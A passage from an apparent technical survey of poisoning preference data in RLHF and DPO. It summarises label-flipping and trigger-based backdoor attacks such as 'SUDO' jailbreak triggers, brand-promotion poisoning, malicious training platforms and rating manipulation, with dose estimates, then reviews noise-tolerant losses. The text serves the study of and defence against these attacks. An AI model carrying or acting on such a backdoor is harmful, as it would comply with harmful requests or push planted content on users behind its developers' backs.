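Features that change during training could also help the attacker. Kusaka and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a network could adapt its features until the label changes have to satisfy only one equation instead of $d$. The attacker could then achieve the goal with only the few most influential pairs. The researchers consider this forecast too pessimistic because training would have to produce exactly those features. In their language-model tests, they computed the flips from the features before training, then trained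 the whole model, and the answers still became longer. Other experiments on full language models measure more directly how many poisoned labels an attacker needs.

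## How many poisoned labels it takes in practice

Published estimates of how much preference data an attacker must poison range from 0.3% to 25%. Some researchers conclude that poisoning is easy, others that the required share is impractical. Much of the gap comes from differences in whether attackers can write text as well as flip labels, and whether they know the developer's model or pick pairs blindly. Researchers also define success differently. Some count an attack as successful if the reward model scores answers wrongly, while others require the finished language model to misbehave.

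### Attacks that only flip labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced RankPoison in *RLHFPoison*. It flips existing labels to make a model write longer answers, which cost users more because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). The team trained LLaMA-7B with RLHF on the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 pairs. RankPoison starts with the pairs in which the shorter answer won. To limit the damage to safety, it keeps only the pairs whose answers get similar harmlessness scores from a reward model trained on honest labels. It then flips the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length.

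When RankPoison flipped 5% of the labels, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than the unpoisoned model's. Only 57% were longer when the flipped pairs were instead chosen at random from those in which the shorter answer had won. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with RankPoison and to 13.7% with random selection. Neither method worked at 1%, and RankPoison needed at least 3%. Kusaka and colleagues later lengthened the answers of DPO-trained models by flipping about 3.5% of the labels in HH-RLHF, so the result doesn't depend on one training method.

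Length is an easy target, though, because the flips only had to cancel a mild preference for short answers. The reward model trained on honest labels preferred the longer answer in 42% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50%. Wang and colleagues also raised the frequency of exclamation marks in answers from 1.7% to 76% by flipping 5% of the labels, but honest annotators probably have no strong preference about exclamation marks either.

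Turning a model against its safety training is much harder. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B with DPO on the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Without changing the prompts, an attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels, even after selecting the most influential pairs. Random flipping had the same effect only at 50%, when the labels contain no information about which answer is safer. This attack has to outweigh the honest labels on every kind of harm, while an attack on a single topic would have to outweigh only the honest labels on that topic. In the cleaning-products example, 26 flips out of 1,000 labels were enough.

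Flips can also create a crude backdoor if the trigger already occurs in the data. Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on prompts containing the word "How". The poisoned model then gave longer answers than the unpoisoned one to 70% of test prompts with the word, but also to 54% of those without it. The share of harmful answers to prompts without the trigger rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, a change a developer could notice even without suspecting a trigger.

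The lowest estimate for attacks that only flip labels comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), by Junlin Wu and colleagues, in which an attacker tries to raise or lower a reward model's score for a chosen outcome. *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety features inside reward models, cites it as evidence that flipping 0.3% of labels is enough. That figure comes from the most extreme case, and the most effective attack differed between robot control, recommendations and text. The experiments tested only the reward model, and a corrupted reward model doesn't always produce a corrupted language model.

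### Adding a trigger to the prompt

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, gave the attacker more power. Their malicious annotator writes harmful prompts, ends each with the secret word "SUDO", and labels the more harmful answer as the better one. Because the annotator also writes the prompts, this is data injection rather than a pure label flip. The goal is a model that complies with any harmful request containing the word and behaves safely otherwise. To simulate the attack, they added the word to a random subset of the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF and flipped the labels of those pairs. They trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

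The reward model was easy to damage. Trained on honest data, the 7B version scored the safer answer higher in 73% of triggered test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the training pairs cut this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% cut it to 28%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning. At 0.5%, the lowest dose, the result was fairly close to chance, which means the reward model had lost its preference for safe answers without gaining a strong preference for harmful ones.

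The language model resisted better. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that many early RLHF systems used. PPO does not train on the two answers in a preference pair. Instead, the language model writes its own answer to each prompt and the reward model scores it. PPO then estimates the answer's advantage $A$, which is how much better the score was than expected, and adjusts the model to maximise

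$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the factor by which an update changes the answer's probability, and "clip" keeps it between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.2. Training makes answers that score better than expected more likely and the others less likely, but moving $\rho$ past these limits in a single round doesn't improve the objective any further. In practice, PPO applies the formula token by token.

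After PPO, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned at least about 5% of the data, and it was stronger at 10%. The larger model was no more robust than the smaller one. Poisoning 3% was enough when PPO went through the data twice or when all the poisoned prompts concerned murder. The backdoor trained on murder prompts worked well on that topic but poorly on other kinds of harm.

PPO's resistance makes sense because it can only reward a harmful answer that the model has written, and a model already fine-tuned on harmless answers seldom writes one. When 0.5% of the data is poisoned, only one training prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and the reward model's preference for harmful answers is still weak. More poison strengthens that preference and puts the trigger in more prompts, which gives the model more chances to write a harmful answer that gets rewarded. Rando and Tramèr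 also assume that developers reuse the annotators' prompts for PPO. If developers used fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during PPO.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker. The HH-RLHF workforce gives some reason to doubt this, since its most prolific crowdworkers averaged about 4% of the data each and wrote the prompts themselves. Two such workers, or one unusually prolific worker, could have poisoned 5% of the data, but only by poisoning most of what they submitted without being noticed.

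### Why DPO looks easier to poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same kind of trigger and the same data with DPO, on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO. But the two attacks differed in how they picked pairs, as well as in the training method. When the researchers poisoned random pairs, DPO also needed 4 to 5%, so the lower figure came from better selection of pairs.

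To select pairs, the attacker trains a DPO model on honest data, computes the margin $z$ of every pair, and flips the labels of the pairs with the largest margins. These are the pairs the honest model orders most confidently, so their flipped labels have the largest gradient weights.

Rando and Tramèr tried something similar with PPO, poisoning the pairs with the largest reward gaps, but this improved the attack little. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-stage training makes carefully selected poison less effective. DPO trains the language model directly on the poisoned pair, so it raises the harmful answer's probability relative to the safe one even if the model would never have written the harmful answer. In PPO, the pair affects the language model only through the scores the reward model gives to other answers.

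The 0.5% figure is somewhat optimistic. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, 0.5% selected poison produced an average of 3.42, almost the same as 4% random poison (3.43). After two passes, it produced 2.09, hardly more than the 1.99 from 0.5% random poison. A reward model trained on honest data scored the Mistral and Gemma answers, and by that measure 0.5% selected poison did about half as much damage after five passes as 4% random poison. At 1%, selected poison roughly matched or exceeded 4% random poison on all three models, so a fourfold reduction in poisoned labels is better supported than an eightfold one.

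To find the most influential pairs, an attacker needs the full dataset and the developer's own model, or a close substitute. Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their most influential pairs at the 0.5% level, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An annotator who guessed the wrong model might do little better than by picking pairs at random.

In these experiments, a well-informed attacker did better against DPO than against RLHF, although Nika and colleagues' bounds suggested that DPO becomes the harder of the two to attack as the target moves further from the reference model. Nika and colleagues left open whether attacks on either method remain feasible outside linear and log-linear models. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that lowering $\beta$ made the backdoor stronger, because the model could then move further from the reference model. A developer who lowered $\beta$ to weaken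 each flip would probably make the model easier to poison.

### Promoting a brand or a politician

In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker wants a model to mention a particular subject favourably or unfavourably, without needing a trigger in the prompt. The attacker adds new pairs whose preferred answers praise or criticise Coca-Cola, Pfizer, refugees or one of three other subjects. A language model writes these answers by working the subject into good existing ones. Some of the added pairs instead prefer an ordinary answer to one that mentions the subject with the wrong sentiment, to teach the reward model the difference.

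The researchers added 3,500 poisoned pairs to Stanford Human Preferences, about 1% of its size, and 2,000 to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, or 4.6%. They also put the poisoned answers into the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. They trained FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, with Best-of-N, in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on the chosen answers.

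Each round of Best-of-N made the planted mentions more common. In the attack that praised Shell on HH-RLHF, favourable mentions appeared in 14% of the top-ranked answers after supervised fine-tuning, then in 71%, 99% and almost 100% after successive rounds. An attack counted as successful if the share of answers with the intended mention trended upward and reached at least 10% after three rounds, and 18 of the 24 attacks did so. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. The attack always succeeded when the fine-tuned model already mentioned the name with the intended sentiment in more than 5.3% of its samples. Best-of-N, like PPO, can only reward what the model already writes, so poisoning the fine-tuning data helps the attacker by making the model write such mentions in the first place.

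Baumgärtner and colleagues also tested the reward model alone with fewer poisoned pairs. When they added 1,000 pairs to HH-RLHF instead of 2,000, the model still ranked poisoned answers above the originally preferred ones 86% of the time, compared with 88% for 2,000 pairs. But it became much worse at telling praise from criticism, so a company might need fewer pairs to get its name mentioned than to get it praised.

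Most of these early experiments tested one or two models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with DPO. In their content-injection attack, they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF by adding the trigger sentence "What do you think?" to prompts and having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. They measured success as the percentage-point rise in how often the model mentioned the chosen term when the prompt contained the trigger.

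Average success ranged from 0.67 points for Yi-1.5-9b to about 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Without the trigger, most poisoned models mentioned the names about as often as unpoisoned models did. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, success was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion.

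A low score in this benchmark does not show that a model is safe. Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla only 5.6 points more often with the standard trigger, but 97 points more often when Fu and colleagues used "SUDO" instead. The score also depended on the name, since the same model scored 86 for Trump with the standard trigger. Poisoning the supervised fine-tuning data instead of the preference data raised the average for Phi-2, one of the most resistant models, from 3.6 to 86 points.

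Fu and colleagues also tested a second attack, called alignment deterioration. They poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for each answer's helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They added the trigger to prompts and swapped the two answers, choosing pairs that were close in overall quality but far apart on the quality under attack. Scores averaged over the four qualities fell by 13 to 33 points, depending on the model, from roughly 40 to 74 for unpoisoned models. Helpfulness fell far more than honesty. In related tests, models that had learned to misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025 also did so for 2026 and 2027, so an attacker doesn't have to include every trigger in the data.

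Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of a name's frequency $f$ rose roughly in a straight line:

$$\log f = a\,r + b.$$

For Tesla on Llama-3-8b, $a = 143$ and $b = -7.41$, so each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about 4.2. Across the models and names tested, the multiplier ranged from 1.8 to 6.2.

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, but their formula predicts that a 0.1% dose would raise the share of Llama-3-8b's answers that mention Tesla only from 0.06% to 0.07%. The predicted share becomes large only after it has multiplied several times. The formula's predictions can also be wrong. It predicts that Qwen-1.5-14b would mention Tesla in about 6% of answers at a 3% dose, while the main experiment found about 65%, and at high doses some of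 the fitted lines exceed 100%.

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small by current standards. Vulnerability varied widely even between closely related models, so these doses are a poor guide to how much poisoned data it would take to compromise a current frontier model.

### Attackers who are not annotators

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a malicious training platform. A developer uploads a clean preference dataset, and the platform finds the pairs on the attacker's chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels before training the reward model. The attack only flips labels, but the platform is a far stronger attacker than an annotator because it sees the whole dataset, controls the training, and can flip every label on the topic. In the cleaning-products example, that would be all 50 labels, only 5% of the dataset.

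Ordinary users can also supply preference data, because some developers train on users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that uses only prompts and ratings. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a false statement and a harmless one, then upvotes the false statement or downvotes the harmless one. After the developer trains on these ratings, the model is more likely to produce the falsehood for other users, even though their prompts contain no such instruction. The researchers used it to insert invented facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news. The attack is closer to data injection than to label flipping, because the attacker's prompt determines what the answers contain, even though the model writes them.

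A user like this could contribute only a tiny share of a popular chatbot's ratings. Adding honest users makes an attack harder if it needs a fixed share of the data, but offers little protection if it needs a fixed number of poisoned examples.

### Share or number of poisoned examples

The table converts the shares into numbers of pairs. The rows for Baumgärtner and colleagues and Fu and colleagues show the amounts they chose for their main experiments, and smaller amounts might also work. The other rows show roughly the smallest amount that worked.

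| Experiment | Model and training | Data | What the attacker changes | Share | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, PPO | PKU-SafeRLHF | Labels only | 3% | 9,900 | Longer answers |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs | Mistral 7B, DPO | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Labels only | 25% | 10,600 | Generally more harmful answers |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs | Three 7B models, DPO | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Trigger and labels | 0.5–1% | 210–430 | Backdoor |
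| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random pairs | Three 7B models, DPO | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Trigger and labels | 4–5% | 1,700–2,100 | Backdoor |
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, reward model only | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Trigger and labels | 0.5% | 210 | No preference for safe answers when triggered |
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, PPO | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Trigger and labels | 5% | 2,100 | Backdoor |
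| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL, Best-of-N | Stanford Human Preferences | New pairs | 1% | 3,500 | 8 of 12 attacks succeed |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL, Best-of-N | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | New pairs | 4.6% | 2,000 | 10 of 12 attacks succeed |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, DPO | HH-RLHF | Trigger and answers | 3% | 4,800 | Name mentioned 0.7 to 82 points more often |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, DPO | UltraFeedback | Trigger and labels | 5% | 3,100 | Quality down by 13 to 33 points |

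The best-known evidence that an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned data was text that models learn to imitate, in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, not preference labels. In that kind of training, no honest judgement competes with the attacker's.

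Evidence from preference data is thinner, and it is mixed on whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Rando and Tramèr found that two training passes with 3% of the data poisoned produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. They infer that the share matters more than the number, but the second pass only repeated the same examples, so the result does not show what new ones would do. The results in *Best-of-Venom* give some support to the number mattering more. Stanford Human Preferences is about eight times the size of the HH-RLHF subset and received less than twice as many poisoned pairs, but the attacks worked almost as often. However, the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data was higher for Stanford Human Preferences (5.1% against 2.3%), which may have compensated for the lower share in its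 preference data.

Other experiments can't separate the two explanations. Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pairs in a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned pairs rose with the share. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested their flipping attacks on real preferences, but with only 50 and 401 pairs and a fixed set of features. A direct test would keep the same poisoned pairs while adding more honest ones, but none of the experiments in the table did this.

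If the log-linear model is right, the number of poisoned labels needed depends on the attack. Pure flips need a roughly constant share of the labels on the attacker's topic, so a million new pairs about cookery would hardly protect the 50 about cleaning products. No honest pair contains a rare trigger, so if the trigger has its own features, honest data don't constrain their weights. A fixed number of poisoned pairs could then be enough, given sufficient training, however many honest pairs there are. With PPO, the share of training prompts that contain the trigger also matters, because the model has to be given them often enough to learn that harmful answers earn a reward.

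## The case for losses that correct for wrong labels

Preference datasets contain many wrong labels before an attacker flips any. If 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy, honest mistakes outnumber the flips in most published attacks. Developers therefore have a reason to deal with wrong labels even if nobody attacks them. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes one of many noise-tolerant training methods, cites a finding that a 10% rise in the noise rate can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer.

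Nobody knows which labels are wrong, and checking them all would mean paying for the annotation again. Supporters of noise-correcting losses argue that developers don't need to find the errors, because a rough idea of how common they are, or of what they look like, is enough to adjust the loss. They also argue that the adjustment takes almost no extra work. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, users of this popular training library can switch on two such losses, cDPO and rDPO, by changing one or two settings. The library also includes IPO.

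All of these losses modify the DPO loss on a single pair, $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the margin in favour of the recorded winner. Reversing the label changes the loss to $\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + z$.

### Limiting the margin: cDPO and IPO

Plain DPO always rewards a larger margin. A model large enough to memorise individual pairs can therefore keep raising the margin on every recorded label, including the wrong ones. cDPO and IPO each set a margin beyond which the loss stops rewarding further increases.

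Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed cDPO (conservative DPO) in 2023. It treats every label as wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the assumed flip rate, and averages the two possible losses:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{cDPO}}(z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + \varepsilon z.$$

Researchers have long used the same idea to train classifiers, under the name label smoothing. The extra term penalises confidence by lowering a pair's gradient weight from $\sigma(-z)$ to $\sigma(-z) - \varepsilon$, which reaches zero at $z = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a margin of 2.2, or 90% confidence in the recorded winner. If the margin goes higher, training pushes it back down.

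IPO (identity preference optimization) comes from a different worry. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples often look unanimous. Even if people prefer one answer only 80% of the time, the few labels in the dataset may all favour it. DPO then drives the other answer's probability to zero, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference model. IPO uses a squared loss with a finite target instead. In terms of the margin, and up to a constant factor, it is

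$$\ell_{\mathrm{IPO}}(z) = \big(z - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2,$$

so a margin above one half costs as much as one equally far below it. Without the scaling by $\beta$, the target is $1/(2\beta)$, and a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference. In toy problems with three possible answers, DPO ended up always giving the same answer at every penalty strength that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tried, while IPO did so only when the penalty was weak. They did not test language models or wrong labels.

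A squared loss such as IPO's is not obviously a good defence against wrong labels. Its gradient on a pair grows in proportion to the margin's distance from its target, whereas a pair's weight in DPO never exceeds 1. IPO limits the damage mainly by keeping all margins small.

### Cancelling the average error: rDPO

cDPO makes the model less confident but does not undo the bias that flips introduce. Suppose that in a large group of similar pairs, honest and attentive annotators would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. If 10% of the labels then flip at random, A wins $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of the recorded comparisons. Plain DPO fits a preference of 74%. cDPO with the correct $\varepsilon = 0.1$ fits 69%, which is even further from the truth.

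Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO (robust DPO) to recover the original 80%. It subtracts the reversed loss where cDPO adds it, and rescales the result:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z.$$

On average over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the honest label. To prove it, let $z$ be the margin under the honest label. The recorded label gives $z$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-z$ with probability $\varepsilon$, so

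$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}}] = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(z) - \varepsilon\ell(-z)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-z) - \varepsilon\ell(z)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The two terms in $\ell(-z)$ cancel. What remains is $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(z)$, and since $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, this is $\ell(z)$.

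rDPO corrects for flipped labels by raising the weight of every pair, including those with wrong labels, by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the increase is 0.125. If 10 of 100 pairs with the same feature difference are flipped, each flip shifts the gradient by one unit of $\beta v$ in the wrong direction, for a total of 10. The extra weight adds 0.125 units in the right direction for each of the 90 correct labels and 0.125 in the wrong direction for each of the 10 flipped ones. The net gain is 10 units, which exactly cancels the shift from the flips.

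The corrected loss is right on average, but its variance grows with the flip rate, so noisier labels call for more data. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate the variance before rescaling. After rescaling, the variance for a single pair is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)z^2/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is $0.14z^2$ at a flip rate of 10% and $6z^2$ at 40%.

### What rDPO guarantees

The main theorem compares the trained policy with the best possible one, measured by the average true reward of their answers. With high probability, the trained policy falls short by at most an amount of order

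$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in the policy and $n$ is the number of preference pairs. To reach the same bound as DPO on clean labels, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs: 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
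- Flips are random and independent, at a rate $\varepsilon$ that the developer knows.
- The policy is log-linear, with limits on the size of its features and parameters.
- The data have good coverage, meaning that the reference model's answers vary along every feature, so the comparisons carry information about every parameter.

The formula also omits some large constants. One grows exponentially with $\beta$ and with the largest margin the policy class allows, and another grows as coverage gets worse. For a full neural network, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the parameter error, but part of that bound does not shrink as the number of pairs grows. The theorem is best read as a statement of how noise affects the amount of data needed. Developers can't use it to determine how far a particular language model is from the ideal one.

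### Discounting badly fitted pairs: Dr. DPO and FA-DPO

rDPO treats all pairs alike, but a model halfway through training already has some information about which labels look wrong. Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced, uses this information without estimating a flip rate. Its loss over the dataset $D$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}_D\big[\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

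In the gradient, the loss multiplies each pair's usual DPO weight by $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}$ and divides it by the dataset average of that quantity, which takes one extra line of code. This shifts weight toward pairs that the model orders as recorded and away from those it orders the other way, more sharply when $\beta'$ is small. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs to which the model gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.37. At $\beta' = 0.1$, the multipliers are 2.0 and almost 0, so the second pair has almost no effect. At $\beta' = 1$, the default they recommend, the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.6.

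Dr. DPO maximises the likelihood over possible reweightings of the data, so it favours the weights under which the current model fits best. That is a sensible way to ignore outliers, but it doesn't defend against the worst possible set of labels. The Dr. DPO paper nevertheless describes the loss as optimising against "worst-case" scenarios. That phrase comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which does the opposite and trains a model to do well on the hardest dataset within some distance of the real one. Like Dr. DPO, Hölder-DPO, a later loss by Fujisawa and colleagues, reduces the influence of badly fitted pairs.

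FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), by Xu and colleagues, replaces the single flip rate with the estimate $\varepsilon_{\tilde x}$ that their logistic regression produces for each pair:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{FA}}(z) = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_{\tilde x})\,\sigma(z) + \varepsilon_{\tilde x}\,\sigma(-z)\big].$$

If $\varepsilon_{\tilde x} = 0$, the loss is plain DPO. Between 0 and 0.5, the loss on one pair cannot exceed $\log(1/\varepsilon_{\tilde x})$, so a label's effect on training fades as the model assigns more probability to the opposite label. At 0.5, the label carries no information and the pair has no effect. Above 0.5, the gradient changes sign and training treats the recorded loser as the winner.

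Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss with a constant $\varepsilon$ and rejected it because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. Xu and colleagues prove that the same policy still minimizes both losses, given unlimited data and the true flip probabilities. In the 80% example, both rDPO and FA-DPO recover the 80%.

The theory is partly circular, because the proof that FA-DPO finds the right preferences assumes correct flip probabilities, and the proof that it finds the flip probabilities assumes correct preferences. In practice, the method first trains the language model for a while as a warm-up, then fits the flip model, and then alternates between the two. In one test with 20% flips, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

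The table compares the losses on a pair where the model agrees with the recorded label ($z=2$) and one where it disagrees equally strongly ($z=-2$). It uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\beta' = 1$ and an assumed dataset average of 0.7 for $\sigma(z)$. The last column gives the preference that each loss fits in the example where the honest figure is 80%.

| Loss | Weight at $z=2$ | Weight at $z=-2$ | Fitted preference |
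|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 74% |
| cDPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | 69% |
| rDPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 80% |
| FA-DPO | 0.10 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Dr. DPO | 0.15 | 0.15 | close to 100% |

Dr. DPO overshoots because, at $\beta' = 1$, its loss on a group of identical pairs is smallest when the model always prefers the response that most of the labels favor. IPO has no row in the table because it doesn't fit a probability. The flips reduce its margin from 0.30 to 0.24, which weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it.

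### Experiments with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2-large, an early language model, continued the first 20 tokens of each review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, scoring positive reviews higher. The team kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The corrections also helped when the team used them to train a reward model for PPO. Average reward rose from 0.78 with the standard loss to 0.87 with the cDPO version and 0.94 with the rDPO version.

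Their experiment on HH-RLHF added no flips to the original labels. The true error rate was unknown, so they tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate by 51% over the starting model's, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

Wu and colleagues added random flips to HH-RLHF at rates from 0 to 40% and trained Pythia-2.8B on the resulting data. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the model favoured the labelled winner, and win rate as how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one annotators chose.

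| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO came first on every measure, but most of its lead in accuracy was there before any flips were added. It was 2.6 points ahead of DPO on the original labels and 3.6 points ahead with 40% of them flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to errors already in the dataset, which is plausible but hard to verify. Oddly, both Dr. DPO and rDPO had higher win rates with 40% of the labels flipped than with the original labels, which suggests a good deal of variation between runs or judgements. IPO was more accurate than DPO with 30%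 of the labels flipped (61.5% against 58.5%), but its win rate on the original labels was lower (50.8% against 54.4%).

rDPO's near-perfect recovery on IMDb did not carry over to HH-RLHF. Sentiment is a single quality that a classifier can score, and the IMDb test left out the close calls. HH-RLHF covers many subjects, has fewer pairs on each, and contains labels that were disputable from the start.

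### Flips that follow a pattern

Xu and colleagues tested label errors that depend on the pair of answers. They built a simulated annotator whose flip probability was a logistic function of features of the answers, then reversed every label for which that probability was at least 0.8. They adjusted the simulation until the desired share of labels had flipped. The next table gives the results with 40% of labels flipped. Win rates are against the model before preference training, and ties count as half a win. HH_Golden is a version of HH-RLHF with a wider gap in quality between the two answers.

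| Model and data | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: best rival | Accuracy: FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: best rival | Win rate: FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 67.3% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 45.0% | 59.0% |

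The baselines included cDPO, rDPO and ROPO. On UltraFeedback with Pythia-1B, rDPO's accuracy fell to 47.7%, which is below plain DPO's and worse than guessing. A correction for uniform noise can therefore reduce accuracy when the noise isn't uniform.

The test favoured FA-DPO, though, because whether a label flipped depended entirely on a logistic function of answer features, which is the kind of function FA-DPO fits. The researchers made the match less exact by letting FA-DPO use only length in these runs. It still identified the flipped labels so well that its accuracy on UltraFeedback was slightly higher at 40% flips than at 10%. On the original UltraFeedback labels, where the pattern of wrong labels is unknown, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but its answers won no more often (66.9% against 67.0%).

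### Tolerance of noise and protection against an attacker

None of these papers proves or tests protection against someone who chooses which labels to flip. Chowdhury and colleagues claim that their method is robust to random flips at a known rate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues claim only that IPO avoids overfitting. The adversary in Wu and colleagues' discussion of robust optimisation is a mathematical device for reweighting data, and their experiments flip labels at random.

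Other papers do not clearly separate attacks from other label noise. Xu and colleagues list "defending potential dataset attacks" among the benefits of robust alignment, but they simulate only errors that depend on the features of the answers. *RE-PO*, a method that estimates the probability that each label is correct, includes adversarial feedback among the causes of label noise. Grouping attacks with other causes of noise makes it natural to expect the same methods to work against them.

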